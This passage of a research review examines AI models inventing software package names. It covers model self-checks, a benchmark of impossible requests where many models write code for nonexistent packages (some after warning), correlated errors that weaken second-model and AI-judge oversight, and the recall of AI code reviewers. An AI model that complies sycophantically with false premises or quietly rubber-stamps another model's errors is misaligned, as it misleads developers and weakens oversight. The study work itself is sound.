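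CodeLlama called most names valid, whether or not they were. On names it had generated, it scored 0.66 for precision and 0.60 for recall. If these are averages over equal numbers of real and invented names, they are consistent with CodeLlama accepting about 90% of the real names and 70% of the invented ones. The same reasoning suggests that it missed about 60% of the invented names generated by other models.

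CodeLlama's 60% miss rate would be enough to amplify errors in the opening section's illustration, where people install 30% of unchecked names and 60% of endorsed ones. CodeLlama would let through 24 of 40 fakes, and people would install 14.4 on average, compared with 12 without a checker. GPT-4 Turbo would let through only three or four.

However, GPT-4 Turbo would also raise many false alarms. Judging by its score of 0.91, it wrongly rejected roughly 9% of real packages. If 960 of 1,000 packages are real, it would give about 86 false warnings and 36 correct ones. A developer who found that 70% of the warnings were wrong might well start ignoring the correct ones too.

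All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Churilov's rerun on newer models didn't include this test.

### Letting a model act on its own verdict

Recognising a fake name helps only if the model then replaces it with a real one. Spracklen and colleagues tested this with a method called self-refinement. They asked a model whether the packages it had named were valid. If it rejected one, they told it to answer again without that package, for up to five rounds. DeepSeek's hallucination rate fell from 16.14% to 13.04%, and CodeLlama's from 26.28% to 25.51%.

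CodeLlama was unlikely to gain much, since it accepted most of its own fakes. DeepSeek's small gain is more surprising. Its scores on the direct question suggest that it accepts about 37% of its own fakes and 93% of real packages. If every rejected name had been replaced by a new one with the usual 16% chance of being fake, the final rate would have been about 7%. The rate may have stayed near 13% because a prompt that leads a model to invent one name is likely to lead it to invent another.

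*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of self-refinement on eight small open models and four programming languages. The average hallucination rate fell from 29.7% to 25.6%, but it fell by the same amount without any self-check when the researchers made the models pick the most probable word at each step.

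Results for individual models varied widely. On Python, self-refinement cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 24.5% to 10.8%, but raised the rate of DeepSeek's 6.7B model from 12.6% to 26.4%. Spracklen and colleagues had found a modest improvement for a DeepSeek model of the same size, so both the model and the details of the procedure probably matter. A developer can't assume that asking a model to check its own packages will help.

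### Newer models judging another model's code

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could find errors that a different model had written. The researchers took working code from GitHub and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 change one element, for example by replacing a real import with one that doesn't exist. They ran both versions to confirm that the original worked and the altered one failed. Eight OpenAI and Anthropic models then judged each version separately. A model got credit for a pair only if it accepted the original and rejected the altered version.

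Claude Opus 4.5 did best, judging 92.1% of all pairs correctly and 83.4% of those with a false import. On the false-import pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 67.9% and GPT-4o-mini 48.7%. False imports were the hardest of the four error types for five of the eight judges. The stronger judges raised few false alarms, and Opus rejected fewer than 2% of the correct versions across all types.

These scores probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary code, because Erfanian and colleagues deliberately kept only samples that had caused trouble for an earlier panel of four judges. Three of the four were OpenAI models, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in the final comparison. A false import can also refer to a missing part of a real package, which gives an attacker no package name to register. Still, these results are better evidence about current checkers than Spracklen and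 colleagues' test, and they suggest that a strong model asked to look for errors still accepts some false imports.

### Requests that take the package for granted

*Refusing the Impossible* introduces 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some call for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a package, programming feature or protocol that doesn't exist.

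The paper's taxonomy classifies a bad answer in three ways:

- **What it gets wrong.** The answer may contradict a permanent truth, such as a theorem, or a fact that could change, such as whether anyone has published a certain package.
- **Where the error would show.** The code may fail to parse, refer to something nonexistent, or run without doing what the answer claims.
- **How the model behaves.** It may present the invention with confidence, warn about the problem but write the code anyway, quietly solve a different task, or give no usable answer.

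Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers. It saw each request and answer along with a note explaining why the request was impossible, so it didn't need to know which packages exist. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model said a package did not exist but wrote code for it anyway, and as correct if the model corrected a misspelled package name. One of the researchers labelled 138 answers by hand and agreed with Claude on 94% of the outcomes but only 67% of the behaviour labels.

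All 17 models were open, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. They included CodeLlama, several Qwen models, Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss, two MiniMax models and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered each request once, and the paper mentions no search or registry tools. It tested none of the leading closed models, so its rates may not apply to them.

Overall, 54% of the answers were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The rest were sound answers that didn't refuse, such as those that corrected a typo. For nonexistent packages and APIs (sets of functions that other code can call), the models went along at these rates:

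| What the request named | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package, or crate | 87% | 84% |
| PyPI package | 63% | 50% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

These percentages come from few requests, including only 12 for npm packages and 10 for Rust crates. But 10 of the 12 npm requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, so if one of these models had passed such a request to another, the second would probably have been fooled too.

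Model size reduced hallucination much less for packages than for mathematics. On theoretical impossibilities, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models of up to about 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of 80 billion or more. On npm and Rust packages, it fell only from 100% to 85%. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model, hallucinated on all 22 requests. MiniMax-M3 had a much lower rate, 50%, but on 28 of the benchmark's 361 prompts it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and gave no answer.

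Going along with a request doesn't always produce something an attacker can exploit. Of the hallucinated answers about nonexistent packages and software features, 77% installed, imported or called something that did not exist. Another 18% contained code that would run but made a false claim about it, such as that it used the fictional package.

The researchers also included 91 similar requests that a model could fulfil. The models gave 1,547 answers to these and wrongly refused only once. GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek seem to have rejected real packages much more often when Spracklen and colleagues asked about them directly. A request for code may therefore make models less likely to object to anything, real or fake. But the comparison is loose because many of the 91 requests had nothing to do with packages.

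### How the wording changed the rate

The researchers phrased each task in one of ten ways. Across all 270 impossible requests, the hallucination rate was 64% when the user wanted an example for internal documentation and 63% when the user was modernising a service. It was 44% for a "quick question" and 43% when the user was learning the language. The rate for the documentation phrasing was 21 percentage points higher than for the two mildest phrasings (95% confidence interval 8 to 34 points).

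Pressure on the user seemed to matter less. The rate was 56% when the user's tech lead had asked for the code and 52% when the user had a deadline. These should have been the highest rates if models simply gave in to pressure. The researchers suggest that the rate depends on whether the request sounds like approved, routine work or an open question.

But each request appeared in only one of the ten wordings, so some wordings may have had harder requests than others. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the type of request, so difficulty is less likely to explain it, but this doesn't rule it out. Even the mildest wordings asked how to do something with the package, not whether it existed, so the 21-point gap doesn't measure the effect of asking directly.

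### One invented name in two prompts

In one of the benchmark's requests, a user with a deadline needs the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite` to load settings from a file. The package did not exist, but 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an install command, example code, configuration options and a security tip about keeping the settings file out of version control. The tip is sensible, which could make the rest of the answer look more trustworthy.

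The researchers didn't ask the models directly, "Is `dotenv-vault-lite` a valid npm package?", so nobody knows how many of the 16 would have said no. There is good reason to expect a different result from the direct question, because "no" answers it completely, whereas the same reply to a request for code leaves the user without the code she asked for.

The request also makes it easy for the model to answer as if the package exists, because it supplies a name that the model is likely to write after `npm install`. The rest of the answer can follow the pattern of documentation for `dotenv`, a real package that does the same job. Djire and colleagues call a planted name a "strong contextual anchor" and argue that methods that only adjust word choice can't remove it, because they never check whether the package exists.

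Both studies tested two of the same models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. DeepSeek Coder judged roughly 80% of Python package names correctly when Spracklen and colleagues asked whether they were valid, but in the 2026 benchmark it went along with every request for a nonexistent npm package or Rust crate. The names and languages also differed between the studies, so the wording of the prompts may not explain the whole gap. CodeLlama did badly in both. It called most names valid when asked, and its overall hallucination rate of 90% was the highest in the benchmark.

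A coding agent usually gets something like the request, whether it is following a skill or a user has pasted in another model's suggestion and asked for a working script. A code reviewer fits less clearly into either case, because a change that imports `statement-tables` implies that the package exists, but the instruction to review the change at least invites criticism. A tool that extracts each package name and queries a model about it separately would use the direct question.

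*Refusing the Impossible* similarly concludes that assistants that receive routine work orders, for instance from a system that turns tickets into prompts, may be at higher risk than those answering a person's question in a chat window. The researchers suggest asking whether a task is feasible before asking the model to do it. For packages, this can help only as far as the model knows which ones exist.

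### Sycophancy or missing knowledge

A model that goes along with a false name may be deferring to the user or failing to recognize that the name is false. In the benchmark, 19% of hallucinated answers warned about the problem and then supplied the code anyway, which is the clearest sign of deference. The share was 29% for the three models that hallucinated least. The researchers conclude that "a large share of the remaining failures are not knowledge gaps".

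This conclusion is weaker for packages. Most of the answers with warnings contained code that would run but could not do what the answer claimed, which was the typical failure on mathematically impossible tasks. The paper's percentages imply that only about one in eight answers that installed, imported or called something nonexistent came with a warning. The rest could reflect either ignorance or unstated doubts. The behaviour labels are also the least reliable part of the scoring.

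Djire and colleagues tested this more directly. They collected package names that Llama, Qwen and GPT models had invented, and told their eight models to install and use those packages. They compared answers with and without self-refinement, which gives a model the chance to reconsider. The rates below are for JavaScript and show the share of nonexistent packages among those named in the answers. "Ordinary" prompts named no package.

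| Model | Ordinary prompts: before → after self-refinement | Prompts with an invented name: before → after self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 14.6% → 14.4% | 88.6% → 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% → 9.4% | 65.7% → 34.2% |
| Llama 8B | 24.5% → 9.9% | 80.1% → 43.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 26.2% → 20.9% | 75.0% → 54.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 40.4% → 22.6% | 65.4% → 55.6% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 30.0% → 20.0% | 84.4% → 75.2% |
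| Gemma 1B | 33.7% → 32.0% | 77.0% → 78.5% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 10.2% → 15.6% | 73.1% → 86.0% |

Self-refinement had almost no effect on the fake package names that Gemma 4B invented itself, but it removed about two thirds of the fakes when the prompt supplied one. Gemma still named nearly as many packages as before, so it wasn't just leaving the fakes out. This suggests that Gemma had often followed the prompt even though it could recognise the name as doubtful. Mistral 7B shows a similar pattern. If this explanation is right, some models are better at catching another model's invention than their own when something prompts them to check.

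The other models don't all fit this explanation. Llama 8B also corrected many planted names, but it corrected a larger share of its own. After reconsidering planted names, Gemma 1B did no better and DeepSeek 6.7B did clearly worse. These two models may lack the knowledge, or they may be bad at self-refinement. Self-refinement also asks the model for a critique and gives it several attempts, so it changes more than the wording of one question.

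Other results suggest that gaps in what the models have learned play a large part. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the models accepted 94% of invented npm packages but only 33% of invented Java APIs. Such gaps explain this difference more easily than a tendency to agree with users, which has no obvious reason to vary by programming language. npm has millions of packages, many of them obscure, so the models may well have learned less about it. The models also accepted only 14% of misspelled names of real packages, and readily corrected the user when they could recognise the intended package.

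A small study, *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), appears to show much greater resistance to planted names. It gave Llama 3.1 8B ten requests that named fabricated PyPI packages. The model used only one name exactly as given, replaced six with real packages (such as `pdfplumber` for `pdfgenius`), and used close variants of the other three (such as `fastvector` for `fastvectorai`). When Djire and colleagues tested the same model on Python, 71.4% of the packages in its answers to planted names did not exist.

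Ten requests are weaker evidence than a thousand, and several of Raj and Sahu's names, such as `smartocrpro`, sound like parodies of package names. The model's resistance may also depend on the prompt, since the same paper lists `pdfgenius` among the names that Llama repeatedly produced in the wider test. The close variants aren't necessarily safer. `fastvector` was already on PyPI, so it would have passed an existence check, but Raj and Sahu's detector flagged its metadata as suspicious. They hadn't established whether it was malicious.

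Researchers could test one model, without tools, on a mixture of invented package names and real but little-used ones. For each name, they would ask neutrally whether the package exists and, separately, make a request that assumes it does. Comparing the responses would distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to apply it. To find out whether sycophancy caused such a failure, they could add a third wording in which the user doubts that the package exists.

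A sycophantic model should agree with the doubting user and deny that real packages exist, whereas a model that had used invented names only because its task was to write the code should not. The test needs the little-used real packages because the model would probably recognise a famous one whatever the user said. Researchers could also move the name from the user's message into a file that the agent reads. If the model objected more often when the name was in the file, that would suggest it defers to the user in particular.

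Even a clear finding of sycophancy wouldn't show that training for agreeableness caused it. To show that, researchers would need to run the same prompts on two versions of one model, from before and after the training that rewards answers people like. The benchmark's 17 models include no such pair. Raj and Sahu suggest that recent instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, helped Llama resist their invented names, but they didn't test a version without that tuning.

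## Five models that invent the same package names

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript, although the models come from four different companies. This overlap suggests that models often don't make their mistakes independently, which makes a second opinion from another company's model less useful to a developer who doubts a recommended package. Sycophancy is an unlikely reason for the overlap, because the prompts were ordinary programming questions and contained no fake package names.

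### How far the lists overlap

Churilov compared the models' lists of invented names in pairs using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest similarity of the ten pairs, at 0.342, with 344 names in common out of 1,005. The mean was 0.219 and the lowest was 0.173.

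These figures look low partly because Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared names by the number of distinct names across both lists. The DeepSeek and GPT lists had 1,005 distinct names between them, and 344 of those were on both. The lists therefore averaged about 675 names each (1,005 plus 344, divided by two), so about half (51%) of what either model invented was also on the other's list. For two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of *J*, the shared part of each list is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), or 36% at the mean of 0.219.

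Choosing a model from another company did not reliably reduce the overlap. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similarity of 0.176, close to the minimum. The most similar pair came from different companies. But the Claude models are the only pair from the same company, so this is weak evidence that the company makes no difference.

The lists also differ partly by chance. Many invented names never reappeared when Spracklen and colleagues repeated a prompt, so two runs of a single model would produce different lists too. Churilov doesn't report how much a model's list varies between runs, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between two models comes from that variation.

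Two models may also have invented a shared name in reply to different prompts, because each list covers about 40,000 prompts. A developer who asks a second assistant the same question needs to know how often both models invent the same name in reply. Churilov gave all five models the same prompts, so he could calculate this rate from his data, but his paper doesn't report it.

### A few names account for much of the error

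The 104 shared names are a small part of everything the models invented, but the models mentioned them often. Adding up the figures for the five models gives these totals:

| | Distinct names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by all five models | 104 (4.6%) | 2,699 (42%) | 26 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 (95.4%) | 3,664 (58%) | 1.7 |
| All invented names | 2,282 | 6,363 | 2.8 |

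Part of this contrast follows from the definition, since a name needs at least five mentions to appear on all five lists. But the average of 26 is far above that minimum. If a developer finds a hallucinated package in one of these models' output, there is roughly a 42% chance that the other four have all produced it somewhere too.

The 2024 models seemed to overlap much less. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. That figure counts each name once, however often it appeared, so a few shared names could still make up a large part of the mentions. The 2024 group also included weak open models with high hallucination rates, which probably added many names that no other model produced.

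Churilov doesn't report how many of his names appeared on only one model's list, so the two studies can't show whether overlap has grown. He reports that exactly four of the five models invented each of another 128 names. Adding the 104 that all five invented gives 232 names that at least four models invented, or about 10% of the total.

Shared names are attractive to attackers because one upload could reach users of several companies' models. However, attackers cannot register four of the 16 shared npm names, which begin with `@ember/`. Only the organisation behind Ember, a framework for building web applications, can publish under that prefix. These four names account for 148 of the 209 mentions of shared npm names.

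Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list and considered the other 12 npm names open to registration. PyPI's security team reported that 41 of the Python names on that earlier list were open under its rules, but didn't say which. Churilov has since revised the Python list, so he doesn't say how many of the current 88 are open.

Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package's name, meaning that adding, removing or changing one character produces the real name. These 54 account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions. A filter for near-copies would flag about half of the shared names, which is better than it would have done on the 2024 names. But the two registries now hold about five million names, so many short names are close to a registered one by chance. Of the 104 names, 81 are within two edits of one. Closeness to a real name is therefore poor evidence that the models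 misspelled it.

### Why different models arrive at the same name

Churilov suggests two causes. The first is shared training text. AI companies collect much of the same public material, and tutorials sometimes call a package by its module name or a nickname, so several models could learn the same wrong name from the same pages.

He doesn't trace any of the 104 names to such a page. His corrections to the earlier list offer some indirect support. They removed 26 Python names because these were correct names for modules whose packages are named differently. All five models had learned those module names, and the code that used them was right, but putting one of them after `pip install` would have been an error. The command `pip install huggingface-cli` in Alibaba's README also shows that wrong install instructions circulate in public text, whoever first wrote them.

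The second cause is that models extend a naming convention too far. Code written for Ember can import a module called `@ember/service`, but that module comes with Ember's main package and isn't installed separately. Many npm packages have names of this form, so a model that has learned the pattern may recommend installing `@ember/service`, even if that command wasn't in its training data. The blended name `react-codeshift` could have arisen in a similar way.

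Shared text can't be the whole explanation. The 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested included three GPT models, four CodeLlama models and three DeepSeek models. Models within each family presumably learned from much the same data, yet most invented names appeared in only one model's output. The low overlap between the two Claude models is further evidence. Searching old web pages for the 104 names would help separate the causes, since a name that never appeared publicly before the models were trained can't have come from a tutorial.

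### Shared errors in other tasks

Research on other tasks has found the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong answer. They analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another.

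When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 12.7% and 33.3%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about seven percentage points on the first leaderboard and two on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for which company made each model.

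Comparing shared errors with random choice can overstate how similar two models are, because almost all models are drawn to some of the same wrong answers. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. Shared errors were still more common than expected by chance, but the average excess was only around 14% of the largest possible. Much of the apparent similarity between two models may therefore come from questions that mislead models in general. This makes little difference to a developer who wants a second opinion, because both models still give her the same wrong answer.

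Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed a related problem, which is that two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. Their measure of similarity removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 0.1%, so the expected agreement is 0.811. If they actually agree on 87%, their similarity is (0.87 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811), or about 0.31. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each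 model gives every option, so it counts near-agreement as well as identical answers.

The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model got 41%.

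Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models on a public leaderboard, more accurate models were more similar to other developers' models. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions, which might suggest that such training makes models more alike. But the researchers only observed existing models, and they note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

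### Newer models used as judges

Most of the models in the 2025 studies are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that choose the better of two answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Two of them were both wrong 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

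Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, it is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones (3/2.12). In a larger group of six strong models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as among Google's three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between strong models and small open ones was much lower, at 0.07.

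The high figure for the strong judges may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key. When a label is wrong, good judges all disagree with it and so appear to share an error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges each err on 5% of the pairs, independently of each other. Their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels could hardly affect the correlation. This problem mostly disappears with package names, because researchers can check the registry to see whether a name existed.

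The researchers also tested whether training on preferences makes models err alike. They trained three small models on preference data for only 100 steps, using a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, and compared them with the same models without this training. The error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is weak evidence about commercial models, whose training is much longer, but it doesn't support the idea that rewarding preferred answers is enough to produce the high correlations.

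High correlations also appear in quite different tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors in estimating quantities. The correlation was not clearly different for models of the same family. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

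### Second models and code

The evidence on code is more favourable to using a second model. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested an old method in which several independently written programs do the same job and vote on the result. Groups of programs written by AI agents were more reliable on average than single programs, but the programs' failures clustered in a few kinds of bug that recurred across agents and programming languages. The 104 shared package names follow a similar pattern, in which a few common errors account for a large part of the failures.

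*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) found no sign that models overlook the faults of their own family. Six coding agents, acting as verifiers, each tried to break the same 88 submissions by other agents. They broke 33.9% of the submissions by a model from their own family and 34.3% of the rest. The verifiers built on Claude Opus broke a much smaller share of Opus's submissions than of others' (40.8% against 65.0%). However, the other verifiers also broke a smaller share of Opus's submissions (17.1% against 29.1%), so Opus had probably just written better code.

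The choice of verifier mattered much more than model family. Changing the verifier model moved the success rate by about 30 percentage points, compared with about two for changing its instructions or effort. These agents looked for code that failed, which gave them evidence that a model answering from memory doesn't have. Shared gaps in knowledge may matter less in that kind of work.

A second model can also add false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews by a different model with a baseline that didn't use one. The best second model found 58% of factual errors, up from 48% in the baseline. On code, a second model found 40.0% of the errors, up from 36.7%, but only 35.6% of its objections were right, down from 46.9%. So developers may have to sort through more mistaken warnings to find the additional errors a second model catches.

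### How much a second checker removes

Suppose that two checkers each miss 25% of hallucinated packages, and that the developer drops a name if either objects. If their errors are independent, both miss a name 0.25 × 0.25 of the time, or 6.25%. If they miss exactly the same names, both miss 25%, and the second checker removes nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m* and an error correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is:

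*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

In the opening section's illustration, there were 40 fake package names. People installed 30% of the fakes when there was no checker and 60% of those a checker endorsed. A single checker that misses 25% therefore lets 10 through, which leads to 6 bad installs. Two approvals may persuade more people than one, so suppose that people install 90% of the names that both checkers accept. The correlations of 0.07 and 0.56 in the table come from Hossain and colleagues' judges.

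| How the two checkers' errors relate | Both miss | Fakes let through | Bad installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.25% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Correlation of 0.07 | 7.6% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 16.8% | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Fully shared | 25% | 10 | 9 |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second checker stops a third of the fakes that got past the first, but the extra trust cancels the gain. If the checkers share all their errors, people install three more fakes than with one checker. Both arrangements are still better than having no checker, which leads to 12 bad installs. The 90% is made up, and nobody has measured these correlations for package names, so the table shows only how correlation and trust combine.

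It also suggests that a weaker checker can be useful if it makes different errors. If the second checker missed 60% of the fakes and its errors had a correlation of 0.07 with the first's, about 16.5% of the fakes would get past both. That is slightly better than adding a second strong checker with a correlation of 0.56. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, though, the three strong judges voting together were right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. A simple majority lets several weak judges outvote the strong ones, so the benefit of variety depends on how the developer combines the answers.

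### Inventing a name and approving it

Churilov's results concern models that write code, and a model may invent a name while writing code but reject it when asked whether the package exists. In a test by Spracklen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo recognised most of its own invented names as fake. If each model instead approved every name it had ever invented and rejected all other fakes, the 42% of hallucinated mentions that involve shared names would pass all four of the other models.

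A model can also approve a package name that it would never have invented. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 16 of 17 models complied with a request for `dotenv-vault-lite`, and nothing suggests that all 16 would have invented that name. Models could therefore overlap more or less in the names they invent than in the names they approve.

Some of the work on correlated errors makes the same assumption. When Kim and colleagues examined models as judges, they compared each model's answers with the judge's own. This assumes that a judge marks an answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. Goel and colleagues asked their judges for actual verdicts and still found a bias towards similar models. Hossain and colleagues also asked for verdicts and still found shared errors. The assumption is therefore reasonable in general, but how well it holds for package names is unknown.

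The shared names may be harder to reject than most other invented names. If models recognise fakes by their unfamiliar names, a name that five models have all learned from public text, or that fits a common convention, should look less suspicious. If Spracklen and colleagues counted each distinct name once when they sampled names for their test, most of the fakes in it were names that only one model had invented. GPT-4 Turbo's good scores would then be weak evidence of how well it detects the common fakes that a developer is most likely to meet.

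Churilov didn't ask his five models whether the 104 packages existed. He withholds the names that an attacker could register, but verified researchers can request the raw answers and ask the models themselves.

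## How many errors AI reviewers catch in code written by AI

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project can review before merging it into the main code. Many projects now have a second AI system review these changes. In a recent benchmark, the best reviewer found 72% of the known bugs, but people had probably written most of the code it reviewed. When ten current models judged code that AI agents had written, they were right only 53% of the time. Neither test's results include a catch rate for invented packages.

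### What a reviewer sees, and who acts on its comments

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes one common setup. The server that runs a project's automatic checks also starts Codex, the company's coding agent, and prompts it to review a change "made by another engineer". Codex returns its findings in a fixed format, and a script posts them as comments beside the relevant lines.

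At a minimum, the reviewer sees the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. Most early AI reviewers saw little else, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its Codex reviewer. A reviewer limited to the diff works quickly but can't see how the change affects the rest of the project. OpenAI's reviewer can also open other files in the repository and run code. In the company's tests, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

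AI reviewers seldom run code, even when they can. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded what ten models did while reviewing pull requests. Reading and searching files made up 75% of their steps, and running code made up 8%.

The reviewer then has to decide which suspected bugs to report. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes several agents that look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. The tool doesn't approve pull requests automatically (InfoQ, 2026), so someone else still has to decide whether to merge the change.

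That person may do little visible checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories. A human took part in the recorded review of 16% of them. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and the remaining 61% had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some of those without commenting. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites a finding that 45.1% of merged pull requests by Claude Code had needed additional changes.

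### Precision and recall

Suppose a set of pull requests contains 20 bugs. A reviewer posts 16 comments, of which 12 each identify a different bug and four are false alarms. Its precision, the share of its comments that are right, is 12/16, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the bugs that it finds, is 12/20, or 60%, so its miss rate is 40%.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone only has to check whether the reviewer's comments are correct. Measuring recall requires a list of all the bugs, including those nobody has noticed, so researchers usually rely on a list of known bugs instead.

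Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to post comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Commenting then saves time on average only if the comment has more than a 31% chance of being right. The threshold should be much lower for a doubtful package name. If a correct warning about malware saves ten hours, looking up the name takes one minute, and a false alarm still wastes another 20, a 4% chance is enough. A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs could therefore fail to flag a package that deserved a warning.

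### What companies report about their own reviewers

OpenAI reports that its reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of pull request, even though the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code.

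These percentages exclude bugs that received no comment. A change to the code also doesn't prove that the comment was right, since an author may follow a mistaken suggestion.

OpenAI also measured the newer reviewer's recall, the share of known problems it finds, using problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. This test can't measure how often both reviewers miss the same bug, because it excludes those bugs. Even so, the newer reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's. Its recall also fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code when the researchers gave it less computation.

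Anthropic's figures come from its own use of its tool. After the company adopted it, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. Neither figure measures the share of errors the tool catches, and the second may understate how often the tool is wrong, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

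DoorDash, the delivery company, measured recall by replaying 105 cases from its past pull requests. It reports a weighted recall of 53.6% for its production reviewer, which combines Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. DoorDash warns that acceptance rates and thumbs-up ratings can make a reviewer look useful even when it misses important problems.

It's less clear how much an AI review increases people's trust in the code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. But Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews didn't make expert developers more confident. The reviews increased the number of minor problems the developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

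### Benchmarks built on known bugs

Independent benchmarks give widely different catch rates, partly because their definitions of a catch differ. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) used problems that human reviewers had raised in real pull requests. The systems it tested, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, found about 40% of them. Human comments are an imperfect standard because people raise trivial points and overlook real bugs.

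For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs that developers had fixed in 11 open-source Python projects, traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI systems to review that request. On 174 such requests, the best systems found about a third of the known bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

Yet 78% of Gemini's comments were useful, according to the average rating of three AI judges. A comment could count as useful if it suggested a valid improvement unrelated to the known bug. A developer who judged Gemini only by its comments would therefore get a much better impression of it than its catch rate supports.

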